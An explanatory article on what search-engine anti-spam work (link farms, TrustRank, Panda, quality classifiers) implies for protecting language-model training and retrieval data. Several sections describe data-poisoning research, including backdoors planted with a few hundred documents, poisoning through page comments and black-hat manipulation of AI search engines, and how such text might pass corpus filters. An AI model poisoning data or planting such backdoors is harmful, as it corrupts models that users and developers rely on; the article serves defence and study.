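# What the fight against search engine spam teaches about protecting AI training and retrieval data

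## Search spam and the two ways web text reaches an AI model

Search spam is web content, links or page behaviour created mainly to gain a page a search ranking it would not otherwise earn. Search engines have spent about thirty years building defences against it. The same public web now supplies most of the text that developers use to train language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Many assistants also look up web pages before they answer. Text that someone puts on the web can therefore reach a model in two ways, through its training data or through the pages it uses when it answers.

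### How a search engine finds and ranks pages

A search engine finds pages using automated programs called crawlers, which follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find, unless the site's owner has disallowed it. The engine then indexes the pages. Google says it analyses the text, groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page of each group and stores the result in a large database. Many pages are never indexed. When a user types a query, the engine finds the matching pages in its index and ranks them.

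That order depends mostly on relevance, which is how well a page's text fits the query, and on importance, which is the page's standing regardless of the query. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 paper by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina that much later work builds on, gives an example of how an engine can compute relevance. Suppose "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page. Its term frequency is 6/30, or 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain the word, its inverse document frequency is 40/4, or 10, and the page's score for the query "apple" is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The page's author has no real control over the inverse document frequency, which depends on everyone else's pages, but can double the score by making "apple" 12 of the 30 words.

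Importance is harder to fake by editing a single page, because search engines infer it largely from other pages' links to that page. PageRank, the best-known method, gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves important.

### What a higher rank is worth

Searchers tend to click one of the top few results, so a page's position largely decides how many visitors it gets. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010), a survey of the field, cites an estimate of what spammers expected to earn from those visitors in 2005: a few dollars per sale on commission from Amazon or eBay, about $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 per new member of a pornographic site. Because very few visitors bought anything, spammers needed millions of page views to stay profitable, which favoured cheap methods that worked in bulk. Some people also manipulate rankings for political reasons. During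 the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first.

The share of the web that was spam is uncertain, even for the years when researchers counted it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003. Spam made up 6.9% of pages in one, 8.1% of pages in another and 18% of sites in the third. They estimated that roughly 10 to 15% of the web's content was spam. Each sample held only a few hundred pages or sites, and judges can disagree about what counts as spam.

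Definitions of search spam differ because some ways of raising a site's rank are legitimate. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the work of making a site rank higher in the unpaid results, and much of it consists of making pages clearer and better structured. Black-hat SEO is the part that breaks the search engine's rules. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use a strict definition, counting as spam anything that raises a page's rank without improving its true value. Castillo and Davison observe that in practice search engines seem to tolerate some optimization, and that the boundary is fuzzy.

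### Boosting and hiding

The 2005 taxonomy divides spam techniques into boosting, which aims to raise a page's ranking, and hiding, which conceals the boosting from people who might object to it.

Boosting works on words or on links. Repeating a few words makes a page score highly for one query. Adding thousands of unrelated words, sometimes whole dictionaries, gives the page a low score for many queries, which is enough when a query is obscure and only a couple of honest pages compete. A third method scatters the chosen words through text copied from elsewhere, which makes them harder to detect with a filter that looks for plain repetition. The words can go in the page's body, its title, its web address or the clickable text of links that lead to it.

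Link spam depends on which pages spammers can write on, and most of the web is out of their reach. They can build a link farm, which is a set of pages they own and create to link to a target and so raise its link-based rank. They can also slip links into other people's pages that accept user-generated content (UGC), such as forum posts, comments and wiki edits. Spammers also buy web domains whose registration has lapsed, because old links to those domains remain around the web and still count toward their rank.

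Hiding does not itself raise a page's rank. The crudest form is text in the same colour as the background, which a crawler can read but a visitor cannot see. In cloaking, the web server recognises the crawler and sends it a different page from the one human visitors get. With redirection, the search engine indexes one page, but a visitor's browser moves to another as soon as the first loads. Neither these techniques nor the difference between what crawlers and visitors see is spam in itself. Some sites have sent crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which search engines may welcome.

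Spammers changed their techniques as search engines changed how they ranked pages. In the 1990s they mainly manipulated page text and addresses, and generated pages by the million. When engines began to use links (the first papers on PageRank date from 1998), link farms appeared. Blogs, forums and wikis then let spammers post on legitimate pages, and by 2005 comment spam was growing. Engines also began to learn from what users click, and spammers responded by posing as users. In 2024, Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* announced new rules against mass-produced pages, abuse of expired domains, and third-party content that exploits a host site's reputation.

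By then, publishers had started trying to appear in AI-written answers. Some of them, Gizmodo reported, called this generative engine optimization (GEO), a name modelled on SEO. The term covers both honest and deceptive ways of writing or placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. According to PPC Land, Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam policies also apply to the AI-generated responses in its search results.

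### From web page to training data

Suppose a gardening blog has an article on clearing weeds from a lawn, with reader comments underneath. The article's route into a model usually begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes an archive of crawled web pages. It is the main source of most open pretraining corpora, the very large bodies of text that language models first train on. Most companies keep their corpora private, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the whole recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts at nearly every step.

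| Stage in building the Olmo 3 corpus | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl archive up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Before any of this filtering, a program strips out the page's code and menus and keeps its main text, often along with the reader comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that most comments on the crawled pages they checked remained after this step.

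The rule-based filters then drop pages that come from blocked spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, contain common spam phrases, or are not in English. The next steps remove duplicates. If another site has copied the lawn article and changed only the header, the procedure keeps whichever version the crawler fetched most recently. A small model called a quality classifier then grades the remaining pages by their text. The developers also sort the pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 grades, then draw more heavily from some of the resulting 480 groups than from others. With papers, code and other sources added, the result comes to 5.93 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. About three quarters of them come from Common Crawl pages.

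Roughly one document in eighty remains after all the steps in the table. A distinct page has better odds, because the archive holds 104 separate crawls and many of its documents are copies of the same page. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another corpus from the same archive, whose developers cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies near the start. Their blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only about one in eighteen of the remaining pages. The order of the steps varies between projects, but *FLUX* (2026), a comparison of open pipelines for Common Crawl, describes their core design as largely the same.

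The model trains on the remaining text by predicting each next token and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model contains no separate record of the lawn article that anyone could look up or delete.

Poisoning means placing text in training or retrieval data to change what a model says. One form creates a backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned training data that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because testers do not know the phrase.

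Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, for example 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The result may not hold for more sophisticated attacks or for today's leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put their documents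 straight into the training data, so the experiment does not measure how many would have survived the filters in the table.

### From web page to AI answer

The second route, through an AI search engine, is much shorter. The engine searches the web, passes the pages it finds to a language model and returns one written answer. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of these engines, including ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Five were open source, so the researchers could run them themselves and read the logs to see what happened between question and answer.

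The system first works out what the user wants and whether it needs to search the web. If it does, it usually rewrites the question, as at least eight of the ten systems did. Google's AI features send out several related searches at once. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system may also search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent weeds. The blog's article could therefore come up for a query the user never typed.

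The system then retrieves documents for the model to use. Some systems keep their own index, and others send their queries to an existing search engine. Google's AI features rely on the company's core ranking systems, and a page must qualify for ordinary search results before they can use it. The system then scores the retrieved pages again and drops those that seem less relevant. Finally, a language model combines what is left into one answer, normally with links to some of the pages. These steps are repeated for each question, so a page can affect answers soon after the search engine has indexed it. By contrast, a page written in 2025 was too late to be included in Olmo 3's web data.

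### Four differences from classic search

A search engine ranks pages, and a spammer has to reach the first few places to gain from it. A training corpus has no such ranking and either includes a page or leaves it out. Olmo 3 is a partial exception because its developers repeated the highest-scoring pages, in some cases seven times.

When a search engine demotes a spam page, later searches show the corrected order. The same remedy works on the retrieval route, where the system looks pages up each time, but it does not help a model that has already trained on the page. Graf and colleagues note that such a model may need to be retrained from scratch. A less drastic option is further training on clean text, which Souly and colleagues tried on models with a backdoor that switched their output from English to German. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the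 poisoned text into the training data.

A classic results page lists about ten links for the user to choose from. An AI search engine gives the user one answer, usually with links as citations, but the model has already selected and combined content from the pages.

Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so spammers have to guess which signals count and, according to Castillo and Davison, try to game any they believe the engine uses. Some AI training filters are public, such as the quality classifier for Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues released with the rest of their code. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run such tools on a text before posting it. Only open projects release their filters, however, and the developers of many other leading models, including some that anyone can download, do not disclose what they trained on.

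## Link farms, TrustRank and the choice of training data

The PageRank formula was public from the start, so spammers could work out what a link farm would gain them. In 2004 researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank, a version of the formula that starts from a short list of sites a person has checked and gives an isolated farm no score. Language model developers have recently begun testing whether link data can also help them choose training text.

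### What a link farm does to PageRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the PageRank of a page p as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p. The number of links on page q is ω(q), so a page with ten links passes a tenth of its influence through each. N is the number of pages on the web, and α, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. People often picture the formula as a random surfer who clicks a link on the current page 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

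A link farm exploits the last term, a static score that every page receives whether or not anyone links to it. With a damping factor of 0.85, this score is 0.15/N, which we can call one unit. A page without incoming links has a total score of exactly one unit.

Suppose the owner of such a page creates 100 more pages, each with a single link to the first. Nobody else links to the new pages, so each has one unit and passes on 0.85. The target page receives 100 × 0.85 = 85 units and has one of its own, so its score rises from 1 to 86 without a link from anyone else. If the target also links back to all 100 farm pages, 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of its score returns to it through them. Its score x then satisfies x = 86 + 0.7225x, which gives about 310 units.

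The gain grows in proportion to the number of farm pages. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) cites a PageRank ranking of 100 million pages in which 11 of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had got there through link manipulation.

### How TrustRank works

TrustRank changes only the static score. It relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, which means that people who make good pages seldom link to spam because they have little reason to. A link from a good page is therefore evidence in a page's favour. Spammers often link to good pages, so linking to one is not evidence that a page is good.

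The method has four steps.

1. Find pages from which trust could spread widely. The researchers reverse every link in the graph and run PageRank on the result, so a page scores highly if its links lead to many other pages, directly or through further links.
2. Have a person inspect the highest-scoring candidates and keep the good ones as seeds.
3. Divide the static score equally among the seeds and give every other page none. In the picture of the random surfer, every jump now lands on a seed.
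4. Run the usual PageRank calculation for 20 rounds. Each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its links, so trust fades with distance from the seeds.

Under these rules, the farm of 100 pages does not raise its target's score. None of its pages is a seed, so each starts at zero and has no trust to pass on. Adding a million pages or linking them in circles makes no difference. The target's score can rise only if a page with a score above zero links to the target or to one of the farm pages.

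Such a link raises a site's score a great deal, however, because TrustRank takes the total static score that PageRank spreads over the whole web and divides it among a few seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 178 seeds in a graph of 31 million sites. With those figures, one link from a seed site with 50 outgoing links adds at least as much score as about 3,500 farm sites would under PageRank.

A seven-page example in the same paper contains both of the method's typical errors. One good page is not a seed and has no incoming links, so it scores zero. One spam page has a link from a good page and scores 0.13, slightly more than a good page that scores 0.12.

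### The test on AltaVista's index

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31 million sites and looked for seeds. The top of the candidate list contained a lot of spam, because some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large hand-edited list of websites, and so linked to a huge number of sites. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 and accepted 178. Each seed had to have an identifiable organisation behind it, such as a government body, a university or a company, so that it was unlikely to deteriorate soon.

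For the evaluation, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top group held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. Gyöngyi then inspected 50 random sites from each group, which took weeks. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while good sites mostly stayed in the same group.

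TrustRank helped less further down the ranking. Good sites made up 86% of the top ten groups, not much more than the 82% in the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of all the good sites. A further 13.2 million sites had no incoming links, so they could not receive any trust. This matters little for a search engine, since such sites rank low anyway. The paper acknowledges that the results could have been biased because one of its own authors judged the sites, and says that no suitable outside expert had the time.

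### Combining links with text

A page boosted by a link farm has a high PageRank but a low TrustRank, so the ratio of the two scores can help identify spam. Castillo and colleagues found that the ratio separated spam hosts from honest ones well, but that a classifier using it alone would have a false positive rate of about 25%. (A host is the site named in the first part of a web address, such as en.wikipedia.org.) *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up to TrustRank, notes that no single method detects every kind of spam.

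Castillo and colleagues therefore combined link measures with text measures, which they believed was new. They used a crawl of 77.9 million pages on about 11,400 British hosts, several thousand of which had been labelled, mostly by volunteers. For each host they computed 140 link measures, including PageRank and TrustRank, and 96 text measures, such as how much the text could be compressed. They trained decision trees on these measures to predict which hosts were spam.

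They also used the fact that spam hosts tend to link to each other. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts linking to them were spam too, while for more than 75% of honest hosts, the share was below 20%. So they ran the classifier once, gave each host the average prediction for its neighbours as an extra measure, and ran it again. They did this twice.

| Information used | Spam hosts caught | Honest hosts wrongly flagged |
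|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% |
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% |
| Text and links | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Text, links and neighbours' predicted labels | 88.4% | 6.3% |

Detection depended mainly on the link measures, while the text measures reduced false alarms. The text measures worked less well than in an earlier study on other data, because the text of these spam pages was more similar to the text of honest pages. Even the best version would be hard to use for automatic bans, because honest hosts greatly outnumbered spam hosts, and an error rate of 6.3% still meant that many of the flagged hosts were honest.

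Other researchers started from known spam instead of known good sites. In BadRank and anti-TrustRank, distrust travels backwards along links, so a page becomes suspect if it links to spam. If distrust travelled forwards, spammers could damage any honest site by linking to it. These methods need a list of known spam, and they miss a new farm with no connection to that list. TrustRank gives such a farm a score of zero by default.

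### Getting links from trusted sites

Once isolated link farms were worth little, spammers had more reason to seek links from sites with a good reputation. They could post links on forums, take over lapsed domains, or pay a site's owner or a broker for a link. They could also build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call honey pots, which are sets of pages that contain useful material, such as copies of Unix documentation, along with hidden links to spam. When people linked to the documentation, the hidden links passed the score on to the spam.

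Paid links are a problem for TrustRank because the site selling them may otherwise be good. TrustRank relies on approximate isolation, the assumption that good pages rarely link to spam because their owners have no reason to, but payment gives them one. A search engine that relies on trust therefore has to judge individual links as well as sites.

Google's best-known action against manipulated links was Penguin, a ranking update launched in April 2012. It lowered the rankings of sites that broke Google's rules, mainly through bought or artificial links, and Google estimated that it would noticeably change about 3.1% of English-language searches. At first Google refreshed Penguin's data only occasionally, so a demoted site could take months to recover even after its owner removed the offending links. In September 2016 Google made Penguin part of its core ranking system. Since then it has run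 continuously and discounted spam links instead of demoting the whole site. This also gives people less reason to sabotage a competitor by buying bad links to its site.

### Do links point to useful training text?

The filters that produced Olmo 3's corpus select pages mostly by their text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reports that this is normal practice. It finds almost no link information in developers' pipelines apart from blocklists and some lists of pages shared on social media.

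Links do have an effect one step earlier, when Common Crawl chooses what to download. It cannot download the whole web, so it decides which hosts to visit, and how many pages to fetch from each, mainly by harmonic centrality. Every other host adds to a host's centrality 1 divided by the smallest number of clicks needed to get from one to the other, so a host that links to it directly adds 1, a host two clicks away adds 1/2, and a host with no route to it adds nothing. A farm of 100 separate hosts that link to it adds 100. A single link from a site that a million hosts link to can add about 500,000, because it puts all of those hosts two clicks away. The measure uses no vetted seeds, so anyone who can get a link from a very popular site can raise their own host's centrality.

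Ostendorff, of the Common Crawl Foundation, asked whether centrality leads the crawler to text that developers want. He took 3 million documents on 532,628 hosts from an early 2024 crawl and scored them with ten classifiers that developers use to select training data. Six rate general quality and four detect topics such as science or medicine. He then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages and had to prioritize which hosts to visit.

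A crawl that visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as one that visited them at random, depending on the quality classifier. A perfect ordering, based on advance knowledge of each host's share of good pages, found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. PageRank did about as badly as harmonic centrality, and both did worse than random order with the classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a widely used test bed for training data. Ordering by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains, such as .uk or .org, that the crawl reached.

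Language explains part of this. The DCLM classifier learned from English text, yet it gives non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts only 0.0005. Centrality also differs between languages, so a comparison across all hosts partly reflects their language. Among English hosts alone, the correlation between centrality and the DCLM score becomes positive, but at 0.064 it is still close to zero. Central hosts also contain both good and bad pages.

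Sampling a few pages from each host worked much better. About half of the variation in classifier scores lay between hosts, so three pages from a host gave a fair idea of the rest. A simulated crawler that sampled three pages from each host and then fetched more from the best ones collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as one that went equally deep on every host. Going deeper on central hosts made almost no difference. The share of a host's pages that Common Crawl actually fetched correlated at −0.08 with their quality across 5.7 million hosts. Ostendorff estimates that the crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched although it had their addresses. He does not consider this a fault, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web for many purposes, not to supply AI developers.

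The results above measure quality by classifier scores, but three other experiments trained models on the selected text and tested them. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated crawlers on a graph of 900 million English pages and trained a 411-million-parameter model on the 20 million pages each crawler collected. One crawler fetched the pages with the most incoming links first, as a stand-in for PageRank. Its model reached 69.5% of the performance of a model trained on the best-scoring pages of the whole collection, compared with 78.1% for a random crawl and 95.3% for a crawler that followed a quality classifier. In 2024, the DCLM project sorted documents into five bins by PageRank and, as Ostendorff reports, found that no bin made better training data than a random sample.

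*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) got a more favourable result by treating centrality differently. It mainly used betweenness, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest chain of links between two others. The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections from the same pool and averaged the scores on 23 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
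|---|---|
| Random selection | 39.8 |
| Hosts ranked highest by a close relative of PageRank | 39.6 |
| Most central hosts, by betweenness | 39.4 |
| Least central hosts, by betweenness | 40.0 |
| Half most central, half least central | 41.4 |
| Best pages by quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Half and half, combined with the classifier | 43.8 |

The benefit came from mixing the two extremes, not from preferring well-connected hosts. It may also depend on model size, because the same half-and-half mixture scored a point below random selection when Badoni and colleagues tried it on a 412-million-parameter model. At the larger size, though, every way they tried of adding centrality to the classifier beat the classifier alone. The link graph seems to contain some information about training text that the text does not, but a high link score is a poor sign of a useful page.

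### Odd names among the most central hosts

Badoni and colleagues list the ten hosts with the highest betweenness. Facebook, Google, YouTube and Instagram take the first four places, LinkedIn is sixth and the English Wikipedia is tenth. The other four, toptohigh.com, articlement.com, gmpg.org and kingranks.com, are less familiar.

The presence of gmpg.org probably has an innocent explanation. The site hosts a small technical standard for describing relationships between people, and many templates for the blogging software WordPress automatically link to it. In 2003, Gyöngyi and colleagues found the same effect in some advertising sites, which had a high PageRank only because of automatic links.

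The paper does not explain the other three. The samples it prints from them are an introduction to business marketing, a promotional text for a shuttle service in Colorado, and an article on branding and the swastika. A site that publishes articles on any subject and exchanges links with many unrelated hosts would lie on many shortest paths and so get a high betweenness score. Link manipulation could produce that pattern, but so could an ordinary open directory of articles. To find out which it was, someone would have to examine who links to these hosts and why. Either way, it is hard to believe they are more important than Wikipedia in any sense a developer would care about.

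### Would trusted seeds stop poisoners?

None of these training experiments included an attacker. They measured whether text from well-linked hosts improves a model's test results, not whether those hosts keep poisoned text out. A poisoned page can still be useful training text in other respects, and Souly and colleagues designed their backdoor to leave the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. The experiments also used link measures without vetted seeds, and it was the seeds that reduced the farm's score to zero. Seed-based trust might therefore still help against poisoning, even though PageRank and harmonic centrality did poorly in these experiments.

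There is a reasonable case that TrustRank would help protect training data. Someone who registers new domains and fills them with poisoned text would start with no trust, however many domains they bought or linked together. They would have to get links from established sites, which takes money or effort and may leave traces. Common Crawl already publishes the link graph, and calculating trust on it takes much the same computation as PageRank. Badoni and colleagues needed less than nine hours of GPU time to compute both of their measures for 13.9 million hosts.

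But two features of training data make the method less suitable than it was for search. The first is that a search engine could leave the sites that trust does not reach at the bottom of its list, while a developer who excluded them from a corpus would lose their text altogether. In AltaVista's index these sites included more than a third of the total, and in *Hubs or Fringes* the least central hosts were at least as useful as the most central ones. A developer could instead draw less heavily on untrusted hosts, but in some experiments an attack needed only a few hundred poisoned documents, and the reduced share might still contain enough.

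The second is that anyone can write on many of the most trusted hosts. Facebook and YouTube are near the top of the centrality list, and most of their content comes from the public. Gyöngyi and colleagues left 22 hosts of personal web pages out of their evaluation because so many different people wrote there that they could not call any host as a whole good or bad. Host-level trust would do nothing against an attacker who posts on a reputable site, and even page-level trust would miss an attacker's comment under an honest article.

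Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues built monthly graphs from Common Crawl for *CrediBench* (2025), the largest recent study of links and credibility. Each graph has over 40 million domains and about a billion links. They trained models to tell reliable domains from unreliable ones. On the December 2024 graph, always giving the same answer was right 53% of the time. The best text-only model reached 72.8%, and the best link-only model 68.9%. Combining text and links gave 83.6%, and averaging over several months gave 85%. Castillo and colleagues also found, in their work on British hosts, that links and text did better together than either alone.

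Nearly all of the labelled domains behind these figures came from lists for detecting phishing sites, which imitate other sites to steal passwords. A version trained only on misinformation labels was right 47.1% of the time on the full test set, which is worse than always giving the same answer. Links also added less when the task was to predict experts' ratings of 11,520 news domains. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.118 with text alone and 0.111 with text and links. None of the study's six research questions concerns people who rearrange their links to fool the model. A classifier that learned what unreliable domains looked like in 2024 may not recognise unreliable domains whose owners know how it works.

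*AuthRank* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It proposes PageRank-style credibility scores as a defence against poisoned documents in systems that answer questions about cyber threats. News of a threat may be too recent to check against other sources, and a capable attacker can copy the format and style of a genuine report, so a signal that does not depend on judging the text is attractive. However, the connections between documents are based on their content rather than on hyperlinks. An attacker who can add several documents might be able to create a small link farm by making them support one another.

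Some other retrieval systems use a site's reputation without tracing links. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each source a reliability score in advance. The scores made results worse for some queries, and the paper leaves for future work the case of an attacker who labels misleading text as coming from a reliable source. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does spread trust between related documents, but its experiments use contradictions that the researchers generated, not text from real attackers. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against false information in long answers, gives reputation a much smaller role. Government and university sites, Wikipedia and major news outlets start with higher scores than forums, but the scores only break ties between otherwise similar claims, so a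 reputable site that carries a false claim cannot outweigh several other sources that agree with each other.

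## Content farms and page-quality classifiers

Links help little in judging a page on an unknown host, so search engines also analyze the page's text. An early target was keyword stuffing, which is filling a page with popular search terms so that it matches more queries. Developers of language models now run text classifiers over Common Crawl too, but mainly to find pages that will raise a model's test scores.

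### Detecting keyword stuffing

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) tested how much spam a program could find from page content alone. They hand-labelled a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that Microsoft's search engine had crawled in August 2004, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. The share on the web was probably higher, because the crawler already avoided some spam.

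For each page they measured:

- the number of words on the page and in its title
- the average length of the words, because some spammers ran words together to match queries typed without spaces
- the share of the words that were link text
- the share of the page's file size that was visible text and not code
- how far the page shrank when compressed, which shows how repetitive it is
- how many of its words were among the most common in English, and how many of those common words it contained
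- how likely its sequences of words were, judging by the whole crawl.

To calculate that likelihood, they cut the page into overlapping runs of, say, three words. The probability P of a run is the number of times it occurs in the crawl divided by the total number of runs. For a page with k runs, the score is

−(1/k) × Σ log P(run)

so a high score means that the page consists of rare sequences. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale. Pages that repeated themselves scored low, and pages of random words scored high. The researchers added a version that asks how likely each word is after the words before it, 20 checks for phrases such as "privacy policy", and eight measures from their earlier work.

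The best single measure, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam. Combining all the measures in a decision tree, which sorts pages by a series of threshold tests, raised this to 82.1%. Ten trees voting together, each trained with extra weight on the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, caught 86.2%. They also wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages (1.3%), so about one in eleven flagged pages was legitimate.

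These measures detect text that no person would write. Ntoulas and colleagues also wanted to check grammar and meaning, but the methods available in 2006 needed too much computation. Castillo and colleagues studied British web hosts and found that spam was harder to catch when it read more like ordinary text.

### Content farms and Panda

Content farms avoided the problem of unnatural text by paying people to write. A content farm is a site that publishes large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. The articles were usually grammatical and on topic, and they weren't copied from other pages, but they contained little information.

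Google responded with Panda, a ranking update launched in the United States in February 2011. Two senior Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told Wired that the company had shown sample sites to outside raters and asked questions such as whether they would give the site their credit card details or give their children medicine it recommended. Engineers then looked for signals that a computer could use to distinguish the sites people trusted from the rest. Google said Panda noticeably changed 11.8% of searches, almost four times the share it later reported for Penguin.

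Google could also check Panda against the sites that users had blocked from their own search results with a browser extension. Google had not used this data to build Panda, but the update affected 84% of the few dozen sites that people blocked most.

Even so, mass-produced commercial pages remained common in search results. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. The researchers found it increasingly hard to distinguish spam from legitimate content, and expected generative AI to make this worse. The study covered only product-review queries, so it cannot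 show whether search as a whole had declined.

### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

Until 2024, Google's spam rules covered automatically generated content. That rule became hard to enforce once language models could write fluent text and a little human editing could disguise it. According to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026), a Google representative still said in April 2022 that machine-written text broke the guidelines, but by February 2023 Google accepted AI text unless its main purpose was to manipulate rankings.

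Google's 2024 rule against scaled content abuse prohibits generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether people, software or both produce them. Its examples include AI-written pages that add nothing for users, text scraped from other sites and run through a translator or a synonym tool, and networks of sites that hide how much their owner is publishing. Google's guidance permits using AI for research or to structure original work.

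In a late-2023 example of the publishing the rule covers, marketer Jake Ward described exporting a spreadsheet tutorial site's list of pages and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup, Causal. According to figures Rijo cites, Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December. The drop came before the new rule, so Google may already have had ways to demote such pages, although a fall in traffic does not prove a penalty.

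When Google announced the rule, it expected its ranking and spam changes together to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. It later put the reduction at 45%. Google did not publish a method that would let outsiders check either figure.

In 2026 Google still enforces the rule in two ways. Its machine-learning system, SpamBrain, demotes pages without notifying their owners, though Google announces the spam updates that refresh the system. Human reviewers can also penalise a site, and Google then notifies the owner, who can appeal. Google has never published how many pages, or what rate of publishing, would trigger action. Because automatic demotions come without an explanation, outsiders can rarely tell whether an update hit a site for mass-produced AI text or for something else.

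### How a quality classifier chooses training text

Classifiers that select training data start from examples of good text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained the DCLM classifier on about 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad. The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written answers to instructions, and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad half was a random sample of web pages that had passed some basic filters. Nobody had judged those pages to be bad. They were used to represent the average web.

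The classifier uses fastText, a fast and simple method that represents a document by the words and pairs of neighbouring words in it and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score that an ideal classifier of this type would give a document x as

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of finding a document like x among the good examples, and p_web(x) is the same probability for ordinary web pages. Text that is nine times as common among the good examples as among ordinary pages scores 0.9. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so a wrong explanation gets much the same score as a right one written in the same style and vocabulary.

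Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents. They chose both the examples and the cut-off by training models on the documents kept and averaging their scores on 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with their chosen examples and 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% instead lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking training text, whereas Google had built Panda on such judgments.

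FineWeb-Edu, another widely used collection, was selected by a classifier trained on a larger model's ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings and tested it on the rest. They then used the smaller model to rate all of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and kept the pages that scored at least 3 after rounding, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on this selection scored 57% on a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on all of FineWeb.

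Llama 3 was instructed to award pages points for covering school subjects, for coherence and a clear style, and for leaving out advertising and other irrelevant material. None of the five points depended on accuracy. The model might still mark down an error it noticed, but the instructions did not require it to look for errors.

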